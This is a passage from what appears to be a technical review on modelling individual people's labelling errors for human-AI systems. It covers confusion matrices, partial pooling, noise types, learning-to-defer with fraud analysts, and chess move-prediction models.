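A new reader at the clinic who has caught all five diseased scans so far has a raw sensitivity of 1.00. If the group's average is 0.80 and the estimated differences between readers give that average the weight of ten scans, the partially pooled estimate is (8 + 5) ÷ 15 = 0.87. The lower estimate stops the model from treating the reader's "no disease" call as conclusive, as it would with a sensitivity of 1.00. Once the reader has caught 190 out of 200 diseased scans, the estimate is (8 + 190) ÷ 210 = 0.94, close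 to the raw 0.95. A reader with no record gets the group's average, whereas a model with separate matrices cannot estimate that reader's sensitivity from data.

With more than two classes, the usual method gives each entry of the matrix a score. In the version that Pullin and colleagues describe,

γ_j[y,h] ~ Normal(μ[y,h], σ[y,h]), and C_j[y,h] = exp(γ_j[y,h]) ÷ (the sum of exp(γ_j[y,k]) over all answers k).

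Here μ[y,h] is the group's average score for answering h when the truth is y, and σ[y,h] is how much that score varies between people. The second formula turns each person's scores into probabilities that add up to one across each row.

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested six models on four language datasets. Three of the models are directly relevant here: one matrix for everyone (full pooling), a separate matrix for each person (no pooling), and separate matrices with partial pooling. Three of the datasets cover word meanings (34 people), whether one sentence follows from another (164) and the order of events (76). The fourth comes from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which 294 players marked, among other things, whether a phrase introduces something new to a text.

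| Dataset | Measure | One matrix | Separate matrices | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Word meanings | Predictive score | −0.75 | −1.19 | −0.63 |
| Sentence inference | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Sentence inference | Predictive score | −5.93 | −4.98 | −4.71 |
| Order of events | Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Order of events | Predictive score | −5.84 | −2.61 | −2.62 |
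| Phrase Detectives | Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Phrase Detectives | Predictive score | −4.67 | −2.99 | −3.02 |

Accuracy is the share of cases where the model inferred the correct label. The predictive score measures how well the model predicted answers the researchers had held back, and values closer to zero are better. For Phrase Detectives, the score covers only players with at least five answers.

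The predictive score is more relevant to a human-AI system, which has to predict how a particular person will answer. It can also reveal differences between models that are equally accurate. When the task was to order events, all three models inferred the true labels equally well, probably because each case had ten answers, but the single matrix was far worse at predicting individuals' answers.

On the word-meanings dataset, the single matrix predicted people's answers better than separate matrices did, and partial pooling scored better than both. Everyone in that dataset was more than 95% accurate, so there was little individual variation to learn and the separate matrices mostly fitted noise.

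Phrase Detectives is the exception, with separate matrices reaching 94% accuracy and partial pooling 89%. The players' estimated and actual accuracy also correlated more strongly with separate matrices (0.88) than with partial pooling (0.76). Paun and colleagues explain that a handful of very good players supplied most of the answers and many weaker players supplied the rest. Partial pooling modelled all of them as varying around one average, which described neither group well.

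Some players in the game admitted to not trying. One of them answered "new" almost every time, whatever the correct answer was. If this player has their own matrix, its rows are nearly identical, so the answers barely affect the combined result. The median accuracy of the players who weren't trying was 55%, because "new" is the most common class. A system that recorded only accuracy would have treated the player who kept answering "new" as a weak but useful source.

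Researchers have since moved from separate models towards partial pooling. Xu and Jurgens found that the most successful models use partial pooling, and that none of the disagreement models they reviewed uses complete pooling.

### Sorting people into types

When people fall into distinct groups, as they did in Phrase Detectives, the system can estimate a matrix for each group. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014) developed such a model in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing* for situations where each worker has given too few labels for a reliable individual matrix. The model infers the true labels and each worker's community of similar workers together.

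Suppose the clinic has had many readers over the years, half of them like A and half like B. A new reader has seen five healthy scans and called two of them "disease". A-type readers call a healthy scan "disease" 35% of the time and B-type readers 5% of the time, so an A-type is about 16 times as likely to produce this record. The new reader therefore has a 0.94 probability of being an A-type, which puts their expected sensitivity at 0.93 before they have read any diseased scans.

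Partial pooling around one average would instead start this reader at 0.80 for both sensitivity and specificity, although no reader at the clinic performs like that. The types add information because they record which errors tend to go together. If people's abilities vary smoothly, with no real clusters, this advantage disappears.

The simplest way to use types is to give all members of a group exactly the same matrix. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) does this, setting a maximum number of matrices and letting the data determine how many to use. It points out that each group can have many labels even if each worker gives few. *Unsupervised Crowdsourcing with Accuracy and Cost Guarantees* (2022) considers grouping reasonable when every group has many workers and learning about each worker separately isn't worth the effort.

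However, requiring all members of a group to have the same matrix can be too strict. In the experiments of *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing* (2014), this requirement produced many groups, some of them almost identical. Letting members of a group differ a little produced fewer groups, which were easier to interpret and included two made up of spammers. This is partial pooling within each type, and it resembles what Paun and colleagues suggest for Phrase Detectives, which is to use a model of the population with more than one peak.

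### What newer comparisons add

Work from 2026 has mostly compared different kinds of individual model. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) used simulated votes from three, five or seven people per item. The Dawid-Skene model recovered the correct label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than majority voting, and 3.9 to 7.0 points more often than a vote weighted by a single reliability figure for each person. An advantage of 3.0 to 3.5 points remained when no voters were deliberately misleading. The lead over majority voting grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when people missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. As with readers A and B, a single reliability figure cannot represent that imbalance, but a full matrix can.

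Results on real labels are less decisive. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting, Dawid-Skene and several other methods on six datasets. The paper's own models, which partially pool people's abilities and allow some cases to be harder than others, gave the best results on four of the six datasets, but by small margins.

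How much a full matrix helped depended on the task. Dawid-Skene did well on photographs of animals that look alike, where 20 people had given about 2,600 labels each. Wullschleger and colleagues' models also improved on this task when they included which species each person confused. On CIFAR-10H, which had about 51 labels per photograph, the majority answer was already right 99.2% of the time, so there was almost no room for improvement. None of the methods used one shared matrix, and all were tested on recovering the truth from several people's labels. A system that receives one label from one person depends much more on knowing that person's error rates.

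Simplifying each matrix can also reduce the number of labels needed. Liu and Wang's judges used an ordered scale, on which "good" is closer to "excellent" than to "bad", but the Dawid-Skene model ignores that order. *AGORA* (2026), which combines ratings from language models acting as judges, uses the order to describe each judge on a five-level scale with 5 numbers instead of the 20 that Dawid-Skene needs. If the simpler description fits the judges well, *AGORA* needs fewer items to reach the same accuracy. It would not suit a task like naming animals, where the classes have no natural order.

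### When labels are extremely sparse

A very simple model is arguably best when labels are extremely sparse, because anything more detailed will fit noise. The word-meaning results partly support this, since one matrix for everyone predicted answers better than separate, unpooled matrices.

*Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (Wang, Lauha and Dunson, 2024) analyses 3,997 ten-second recordings from Finland in which 46 birdwatchers listed the bird species they heard. Each person annotated about 129 recordings, so 97% of the possible answers were missing. The paper compares majority voting with four models, which differ in whether a person's error rates can vary between species and whether the model accounts for species that tend to occur together.

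| Model | Error rates for each person | Species that occur together | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | Same for all species | Ignored | 0.905 | 0.0172 |
| Species-specific skill | Vary by species | Ignored | 0.903 | 0.0163 |
| Co-occurrence | Same for all species | Included | 0.905 | 0.0174 |
| Most flexible | Vary by species | Included | 0.881 | 0.0165 |

The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a species that is present above one that is absent, so higher is better. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. An experienced ornithologist supplied the reference answers for the AUC on 115 recordings that the simplest model had been especially uncertain about.

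The most flexible model had the lowest AUC of the four, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating each person's skill on each species from so few answers. But even the simplest model gives each person their own sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and uses assumptions about typical birdwatchers to steady the estimates. Majority voting, which treats everyone as equally reliable, had a lower AUC than all four models, at 0.849. These results count against splitting each person's error rates too finely, but they don't support giving everyone the same matrix.

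In simulations, letting skill vary by species helped most when labels were scarcest. With an average of 0.8 annotations per recording, the mean squared error in people's estimated sensitivity was 0.024 for the simplest model and 0.007 for the one with species-specific skill. With four annotations per recording, the errors were 0.0021 and 0.0015. The simulated people were equally good at all species, but the more detailed model still did better because its extra layer pulled the estimate of each person's overall skill more firmly towards a typical value. Wang and colleagues say that an overly simple model may be preferable for judging people's ability from extremely sparse labels, but they are referring to a model that ignores which species occur together.

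## What does a confusion matrix miss about the way people err?

Giving Reader A a separate matrix changed the decision in the last example, but that matrix still treats every healthy scan as equally likely to cause a false alarm. Suppose A answers "disease" for 60% of healthy scans with dense tissue and 10% of healthy clear scans, and the two kinds are equally common, which gives the 35% in A's matrix. The AI again gives a 0.25 probability of disease, and A answers "disease".

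| What the system uses | Chance of "disease" if diseased | Chance of "disease" if healthy | Combined probability of disease | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own matrix, any scan | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.475 | No disease |
| A's rates for dense scans | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.345 | No disease |
| A's rates for clear scans | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.760 | Disease |

When A answers "disease", the odds of disease rise by a factor of only 1.6 on a dense scan, but 9.5 on a clear one. The figure from A's matrix is correct on average but wrong for both kinds of scan. Take 1,600 scans to which the AI gives a 0.25 probability of disease, half of them dense and half clear. A labels 550 of the dense scans and 250 of the clear ones "disease", and 190 in each group are diseased, so A is right on 380 of these 800 scans, or 47.5%. With A's matrix, the system answers "no disease" for all 800. It misses 190 diseased clear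 scans that it could have caught by accepting 60 false alarms.

A rejector using A's matrix would make mistakes on the same scans. It would estimate A's chance of being right at 0.725, just below the AI's 0.75, and assign every scan to the AI. A's actual chance is 0.54 on dense scans and 0.91 on clear ones, so the clear scans should go to A.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that A catches 95% of diseased scans whatever the tissue, that the system can tell dense scans from clear ones, and that within each kind of tissue, A's answer is independent of the AI's output once the true class is known. The AI's 0.25 probability of disease also has to be right for dense and clear scans separately. If 40% of the dense scans and 10% of the clear ones were diseased, the average would still be 25%, but the probability of disease when A answers "disease" would be 0.514 for both.

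A's 65% specificity depends as much on the clinic's scans as on A. At a hospital where 80% of healthy scans were dense, A would clear only 50% of healthy scans, even while reading scans the same way.

### Do errors depend only on the true class?

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) tested this on CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image, and about 18% of individual labels were wrong.

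The researchers sorted the images of each true class into five clusters, using a neural network's internal description of each image, and counted how often workers gave each label within each cluster. If errors depended only on the class, the label frequencies in all five clusters of deer would match the deer row of the confusion matrix, apart from chance variation. For comparison, the researchers generated artificial labels that had the same average error rates but depended only on the class.

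The rows for the human labels clearly differed across clusters, while the rows for the artificial labels were nearly identical. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that human errors depend only on an image's class (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). This p-value exaggerates the strength of the evidence because the ten repetitions behind it reused the same human labels, and it does not measure how large the differences are. Because the test pooled all the workers, it shows that a crowd's errors depend on the image, but not that each worker has their own pattern.

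The overall conclusion was the same for CIFAR-100N, a companion dataset with 100 classes, although about half of its classes still looked compatible with errors that depend only on an image's class. Each class has 500 images with one label each, so moderate differences between clusters would be hard to detect.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* that people's accuracy varied strongly with how long an image took to label and how much people agreed about it. The link with agreement is partly circular, since people tend to disagree about the images that many of them get wrong, but labelling time does not have this problem. The two papers share two authors, so this is supporting evidence rather than an independent replication. Kerrigan and colleagues, a different group, reported a similar pattern on ImageNet-16H, where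 people's error rate roughly quadrupled with distortion although the classes stayed the same.

Liu and colleagues also found that people's accuracy rose only slightly with the AI's confidence (a slope of 0.11, against 1.00 for the AI's own accuracy). A system therefore cannot rely on the AI's confidence alone to predict which images a person will find hard.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

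Sensitivity to dense tissue is one of several ways in which people's errors vary. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein offer a way to sort them in their book *Noise* (2021), which calls the average error bias and the variability of errors noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to radiation oncology, gives the two basic equations:

mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

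system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, such as when one oncologist always outlines larger tumour volumes than another. Pattern noise is the remaining variation in how judges respond to particular cases. Part of it is stable, such as an oncologist's habits with one tumour subtype. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from temporary influences such as fatigue or time pressure.

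On healthy scans, Reader A answers "disease" 30 percentage points more often than Reader B, which is level noise. If B's false-alarm rate is 5% on both dense and clear scans, the gap is 55 points on dense scans and 5 on clear ones. The variation around the 30-point average is stable pattern noise. If A calls a scan "disease" on Monday and the same scan "no disease" on Friday, the inconsistency is occasion noise.

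Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, puts these parts into one equation for a judge's impression of a case:

logit(q̂) = logit(q) + (β + δ) · x + ε

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, q is the true probability, and q̂ is the judge's impression of it. The case's features are x, and β is the tilt that all judges share in response to them. δ is one judge's lasting departure from that shared tilt, and ε is chance variation, new for every judgement. In the book's terms, β is bias, δ covers level noise and stable pattern noise, and ε is occasion noise. A confusion matrix does not include x, so it can record a tilt only to the extent that the tilt varies with the true class.

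| Source of error | Global matrix | Individual matrix | Individual behaviour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias that everyone shares | Average for each true class | Average for each true class | Yes, including variation with the features |
| Level noise | No, it averages people together | Yes | Yes |
| Stable pattern noise | No | Only differences between true classes | Yes, if the system observes the relevant features |
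| Occasion noise | Only as part of an average error rate | Only as part of an average error rate | As a chance of error that varies by case, and more closely if the system records the occasion |

If every reader at the clinic overcalled dense scans, that would count as bias, and one function of the features could capture it without a separate model for each reader.

The book's equations suit numerical judgements, such as prison sentences, better than class labels. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to yes-or-no labels, measuring level noise as the standard deviation of people's average answers. On an equal mix of diseased and healthy scans, A answers "disease" 65% of the time and B 35%, so their level noise is 0.15 even though they are equally accurate. The audit found level and pattern noise among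 both six annotators in a laboratory setting and 244 online workers, on questions as simple as whether "He drinks milk" is plausible.

### Features of the case and social groups

Stable pattern noise is easiest to see in judgements about language. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets in which people rated texts as hateful, toxic or offensive. It looked for effects of the text, effects of the rater, and interactions, where a feature of the text matters more to some raters than to others.

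In one dataset of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect by itself. But hateful words influenced ratings more the older the rater was. Comparing the average ratings of older and younger raters could easily miss this, because the difference appears only on certain comments. The model also gave each rater a separate baseline, which may have absorbed some of the differences between groups.

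A confusion matrix can also obscure a rater's opposite tendencies on different kinds of text. Maurer and colleagues describe an earlier finding that more conservative raters judged anti-Black statements less toxic than other people did, but judged text in African American English more toxic. The confusion matrix of a rater with both tendencies would show some missed toxicity and some false alarms, but not which texts produced them.

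The patterns differed considerably between the four datasets, so a designer cannot assume that an effect found in one will hold in another. Xu and Jurgens similarly conclude from the wider literature that group identity matters most in socially charged tasks, and that demographic attributes do not consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging word similarity. They also warn against predicting one person's answers from a group average. A behaviour model can avoid this by learning from the person's own answers.

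### Inconsistency, fatigue and drift

A confusion matrix can't distinguish between two explanations for A's 60% false-alarm rate on healthy dense scans. A might always call the same 60% of those scans "disease" and always clear the rest, because of some unrecorded feature. Or A might have a 60% chance of answering "disease" each time, whichever of those scans is shown. Showing A the scans twice would distinguish the two cases, since a consistent A would repeat every answer and an inconsistent A would repeat only about 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²). It would also show how much a better model could achieve. With the right features, a model could predict the consistent A perfectly, but no model could predict the inconsistent A's answer more than 60% of the time.

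In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test with 16 crowdworkers, who labelled 50 texts for each of four language tasks and relabelled them two weeks later. The workers repeated their own answers 74.2% of the time, ranging from 69.2% for judging sentiment to 80.5% for deciding whether a phrase refers to something. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so 74.2% is not a general rate of consistency.

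Workers contradicted themselves on about 26% of the texts and disagreed with one another on 33.3%. Most of the disagreement between workers would therefore have remained even if they had all shared the same tendencies, which limits how much a system could gain on these texts by knowing who was answering.

People's inconsistency also limits how well any model can predict their answers. When people judged twice whether language was offensive, choosing between two labels, they repeated 74.4% of their answers. If each person's two answers were independent draws with the same probabilities, no model could predict a single answer correctly more than about 85% of the time, because 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.744.

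People can be far more consistent when the task is routine. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert tagging the grammar of medieval Latin documents repeated over 99% of their decisions on word sequences that came up again weeks or months later. The documents are formulaic, and the paper treats its figures as an upper limit for the rest of the text.

Inconsistency can also follow a pattern. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, asked an expert to divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, then repeat the work between five weeks and ten months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but changed many of the labels. In two of the myths, the same functions often reappeared one step earlier or later. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the study tested only one expert, who had also designed the labels.

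Some occasion noise has causes that a system could record. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman says that judges' sentences can vary with the outside temperature. Xu and Jurgens list order effects, fatigue and satisficing (settling for an answer that is good enough) among the influences that shift annotators' responses over time, though they give no effect sizes. If a reader catches 90% of diseased scans in the morning and 70% late in the day, with equal numbers of diseased scans in each period, the reader's matrix will show 80%, which is wrong for both periods. A behaviour model could use the time of day or the number of scans already read as an input.

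Drift is a lasting change in how someone judges. A matrix estimated before the change describes how they used to judge. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies that varied the gap between a person's first and second labels for the same item. In one, on matching words between a text and its translation, consistency fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, consistency fell as the gap grew from a few minutes to a few days.

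Both results are consistent with drift, but also with fading memory, since people who remember their earlier answer can repeat it. Counting repeated answers cannot distinguish between these explanations. A change in one direction, such as a false-alarm rate that rises month after month, would be clearer evidence of drift.

### When a wrong matrix gives the right decision

An error model that is wrong about a person can still lead to the right decision, because the error changes the combined answer only for some AI probabilities. The same is true of the choice between shared and individual matrices. The table gives the thresholds above which the combined answer is "disease".

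| A's answer | Threshold on dense scans | Threshold on clear scans | Threshold from A's own matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Disease" | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| "No disease" | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

A's matrix gives the wrong decision only when the AI's probability falls between the matrix's threshold and the correct threshold. If A answers "disease", this happens between 0.27 and 0.39 on dense scans and between 0.10 and 0.27 on clear ones. If A answers "no disease", the ranges are narrower. At an AI probability of 0.05 or 0.60, tissue does not affect the decision.

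A wrong decision also does more harm when the case is clear than when it is close. If the correct combined probability is p, choosing the less likely answer adds |2p − 1| errors per case on average. That is 0.04 when p is 0.52, but 0.52 for the clear scans in the example, where p is 0.76. A clinic that uses the probability itself, for instance to decide who needs another test, is affected by an inaccurate probability even when the decision is right.

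Wei and colleagues' experiments on training AI models give the matrix some further support. Forward T, one of the methods they tested, uses a single class-level matrix to correct for wrong labels during training. On CIFAR-10, its classifiers were 4 to 7 percentage points less accurate when trained on human labels than on artificial labels with the same average error rates, but on CIFAR-100 they were no less accurate.

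Ordinary training with no correction lost 4 to 9 points on CIFAR-10, so the drop came largely from human errors being harder to learn from rather than from the matrix. On the human labels, Forward T still beat ordinary training on five of the six label sets, by 0.5 to 2.1 points, even though the researchers had shown its matrix to be wrong.

On labels from single workers, Forward T reached 86% to 87% accuracy, while DivideMix, which first tries to separate correct labels from wrong ones, reached about 95%. DivideMix also trains two networks and alters the training images, so not all of that advantage comes from how it treats errors. These experiments concern learning from human labels and do not measure how much accuracy is lost by using a matrix when a system combines a person's answer with an AI's.

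### When the "error" is a legitimate disagreement

An error rate is only as reliable as the ground truth behind it. In the clinic, a biopsy can show that A was wrong, but no test can show that someone was wrong to find a joke offensive. If 70% of raters find the joke harmless and the system treats the majority view as the truth, the other 30% are wrong by definition. Their confusion matrices then count a minority view as unreliability, and the combination formula gives their answers less weight.

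Sibony defines noise as "unwanted variability", but variability is not always unwanted. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman gives the example of film reviewers, who would be of little use if they all agreed. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that differences between annotators often reflect subjectivity or several plausible answers, and that researchers should keep this information. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues count a label as variation if the annotator's reason for it is valid, and as an error if not.

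Tasks that seem objective have this problem too. Some CIFAR-100 images show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but Wei and colleagues found that people were more likely to answer "man". That answer counts as an error even though there is a man in the picture.

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) collected new labels for whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other. People disagreed systematically even about some pairs on which the few original annotators had been unanimous. In 83% of responses, they chose just one label. Much of the variation therefore came from people holding different views rather than from each person being unsure.

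The choice of ground truth can change how accurate a person or an AI appears. Kejriwal and colleagues found that noise in the ground-truth labels shifted estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases, and estimates of ChatGPT's by more than 4%.

Repeated labelling might help to separate disagreement from error. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that if people disagree with each other but give the same answers each time, they probably hold different views, but if they also contradict themselves, the case is probably ambiguous or the labelling careless. To check this, two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. The categories did not explain how often people agreed with each other or with themselves. The researchers also struggled to agree on the categories, with scores from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks, where 0 is the agreement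 expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

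## How are individual behaviour models built, and how well do they predict a person's errors?

An individual behaviour model can in principle learn that Reader A overcalls dense scans. Its designer must first decide whether the model should predict which answer the person will give or only whether that answer will be right.

Suppose the AI gives a dense scan a 0.25 probability of disease. With A's rates from the last example, a correctness model would output a 0.54 probability that A is right, and an answer model would output a 0.69 probability that A answers "disease". To decide whether to delegate, the rejector only has to compare the 0.54 with the AI's 0.75 probability of being right. The clinic could also use the 0.54 to choose between A and another reader.

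The combination formula needs A's chance of answering "disease" both if the scan is diseased (0.95) and if it is healthy (0.60), whereas the 0.69 is an average of the two. To get them separately, the designer can add the true class to the answer model's inputs during training. The true class of a new scan is unknown, so the system runs the model once for each possible class.

An answer model can be trained on a person's past answers alone, but a correctness model also needs the ground truth for those cases. The correctness model can predict when a mistake is likely, and the answer model can predict which mistake to expect. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) built both kinds for chess. One network predicts a player's next move, and another predicts whether that move will be a serious mistake.

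### Four ways to represent a person

The most direct way to model individual behaviour is to train a separate model for each person. Designers often fine-tune a model of people in general, which means they continue training it on one person's record. Either way, what the system learns about one person does not help it model anyone else, so someone with a short record gets a poor model.

A shared network with a separate output layer for each person avoids some of this waste. The network turns each case into a list of numbers that describe it, and each person's layer uses those numbers to predict the probabilities of that person's answers. With scans, the shared part could learn to measure tissue density from everyone's answers. A's layer would then only have to learn how strongly density pushes A towards "disease". These layers can still be large. With 500 numbers per case and ten classes,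 each person's layer has about 5,000 weights to estimate.

A learned vector is smaller. Each person has a short list of numbers, also called an embedding, which enters the shared network together with the case. People who answer alike end up with similar vectors. Xu and Jurgens note that this approach can handle thousands of annotators with few labels each, which is difficult with separate output layers. To train an answer model of this kind, one minimises

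L = −(1/N) × (the sum of log P(h_ij | x_i, e_j) over all N recorded answers).

Here x_i is the features of case i, e_j is person j's vector, and h_ij is that person's answer. An answer the model assigned a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the total before the division by N, and one it assigned 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the network and all the vectors together to lower the average loss. If A keeps answering "disease" on healthy dense scans, changing A's vector so that the network predicts those answers lowers the loss.

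In the last approach, the model takes a small set of the person's past answers as input alongside the new case, and stores no settings for that person. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) uses meta-learning to train a rejector across many experts, so that it can draw conclusions about any expert from a few examples. When a new reader joins the clinic, the system needs only a few of their answers and no further training. In tests on traffic signs and skin lesions, the method worked best when the experts differed most from each other. The paper does not cover experts whose behaviour changes after training, which it leaves to future work.

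| Representation | What is specific to one person | What a new person requires |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model | A whole model | A new model, trained on their record |
| Own output layer | The last layer of a shared network | A new layer, trained on their record |
| Learned vector | A short list of numbers | A new vector, while the network can stay fixed |
| Set of past answers | A few answered cases | Those answers, with no training |

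### One model for a whole team of fraud analysts

In most organisations, a system can delegate to several people, each of whom can handle only a limited number of cases a day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system designed for this situation. DeCCaF combines an AI that estimates the probability of fraud, a model that predicts whether an analyst will be correct, and an assigner that distributes the cases.

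One correctness model covers the whole team. It takes the features x of a case and the identity j of an analyst, and outputs q(x, j), the estimated probability that the analyst would judge the case correctly. This resembles the learned vector, except that the model is a set of decision trees and the identity is one more input. If some type of application confuses everyone, the trees can learn this from all the analysts' decisions. They can also make different predictions for one analyst where that analyst's record supports it.

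The training loss is

L = −(1/N) × (the sum over past decisions of log q(x_i, j_i) if the analyst was right, or log(1 − q(x_i, j_i)) if the analyst was wrong).

Each past case contributes one term, for the one analyst who judged it. Alves and colleagues point out that earlier methods for several experts assumed every expert had judged every training case, which is rare in practice and expensive to arrange. To allow for unequal costs, they multiply each term by the cost of getting that case wrong.

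The assigner then takes a batch of cases, such as one day's alerts, and looks for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions. Every case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and each analyst receives a set number of cases.

Suppose two analysts can each take one case. The first has a 0.95 chance of being right on case 1 and 0.90 on case 2, and the second has 0.90 and 0.60. A system that assigns the cases in order, each to the best available analyst, would give case 1 to the first analyst and case 2 to the second, for a total of 1.55 expected correct decisions. Swapping them raises the total to 1.80, because the first analyst is better at both cases but has a much larger advantage on case 2.

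Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million bank account applications, modelled on anonymised real ones. Of the applications in the dataset, 1.1% are fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and either the AI or one of nine simulated analysts decided whether to reject each one. For the training data, each alert went to one randomly chosen analyst, which produced about 2,900 decisions per analyst.

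The six scenarios combined two alert rates with three cost ratios. The alert model flagged 5% or 15% of legitimate applications, and a missed fraud cost about 3.5, 18 or 88 times as much as a false alarm. In the test, the AI and each analyst had to take about a tenth of the alerts. One of the alternatives used a separate correctness model for each analyst, trained only on that analyst's decisions. The costs in the table are per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counting as 1, so they are comparable only within a row.

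| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a missed fraud in false alarms | AI alone | Random assignment | Separate models | DeCCaF | Runs in which DeCCaF beat separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 52% |
| 5% | 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 | 76% |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 96% |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 84% |
| 15% | 18 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 100% |
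| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 96% |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in all six scenarios, and its lead over the separate models was statistically significant in five. In three scenarios, the separate models did no better than random assignment. Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced costs by 8.4% on average, but do not state the baseline. The rounded figures in the table give an average reduction of about 9% against separate models and 13% against random assignment, so the baseline is probably the separate models or something close to them.

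They conclude that modelling the team jointly helps. However, the two systems also assigned cases differently. The system with separate models gave each alert to the highest-scoring analyst who still had capacity, as in the case-by-case assignment that scored 1.55 above, while DeCCaF optimised assignments across the whole batch. Both kinds of model distinguished the cases an analyst would get right from those the analyst would get wrong about equally well, though the joint model was slightly better on average. Some or even most of the saving could therefore come from the assignment method. Testing both kinds of model with the same method would show how much.

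The results for the highest cost ratio are also hard to credit to better knowledge of the analysts. In the two scenarios with that ratio, both kinds of model ranked an analyst's cases worse than chance (an AUC below 0.50), yet in one of them DeCCaF still cost 15% less than the separate models. Alves and colleagues suggest that a system can gain in such conditions by choosing well which cases to leave to the AI. Costly errors were also very rare in these scenarios. The analysts missed a fraud in about 0.3% of decisions, or roughly nine examples in each analyst's 2,900 decisions.

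### Predicting real people's moves in chess

Chess is the best-documented test of behaviour models on real people, because online platforms record every move and some people have played tens of thousands of games. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which a model predicts the move the person played.

A chess position usually has dozens of legal moves, so even 50% accuracy is far above chance. The definition comes from *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces the newest model in the Maia series.

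The original Maia, built by McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, is a neural network trained on human chess games from the platform Lichess. It has nine versions, one for each band of player ratings, so it models groups of similar strength rather than individuals. The researchers first tried weakening the strong chess program Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it searches, but this predicted people's moves poorly. At almost every skill level, the strongest version of Stockfish predicted moves better than the weakened ones did. Making a good player search less therefore cannot reproduce the distinct pattern of weaker players' mistakes.

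McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, then built a separate model for each of 400 players by fine-tuning Maia on that player's games. They left out the first ten moves of each game (five per side) because players often repeat their openings. On average, a player's own model was 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best skill-level version of Maia. For players with only 1,000 games, however, the individual model was worse than the skill-level one, probably because it overfitted. The gains appeared at 5,000 games, which fewer than 1% of Lichess players have reached.

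The individual models were better at predicting both mistakes and good moves, although every model predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also used the models to identify players, by checking which of the 400 models best predicted a set of 100 games. They identified the right player 98.3% of the time using all moves, and 98.9% using only moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The players therefore differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as in how often they made them.

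Identifying a player is much easier than predicting a single decision, though. Suppose a model of one player correctly predicts 55% of that player's moves and 50% of anyone else's. Over 4,000 moves, it would make about 2,200 correct predictions for its own player and 2,000 for another, a gap of more than six standard deviations. But a delegation system decides one case at a time, so the relevant advantage is only the five percentage points on a single move.

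Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the number of games needed from each new player to about 20. Their model, Maia4All, starts from Maia-2, a single network with a learned vector for each skill level. They first trained this network together with individual vectors for a set of "prototype" players with long records, which made it more responsive to differences between individuals. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes who play most like them. The average of those prototypes' vectors, weighted by similarity, becomes the new player's starting vector. Training then adjusts only this vector.

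The table covers both studies. They used different players and skill-level models, so the useful comparison is between the two accuracy figures in each row.

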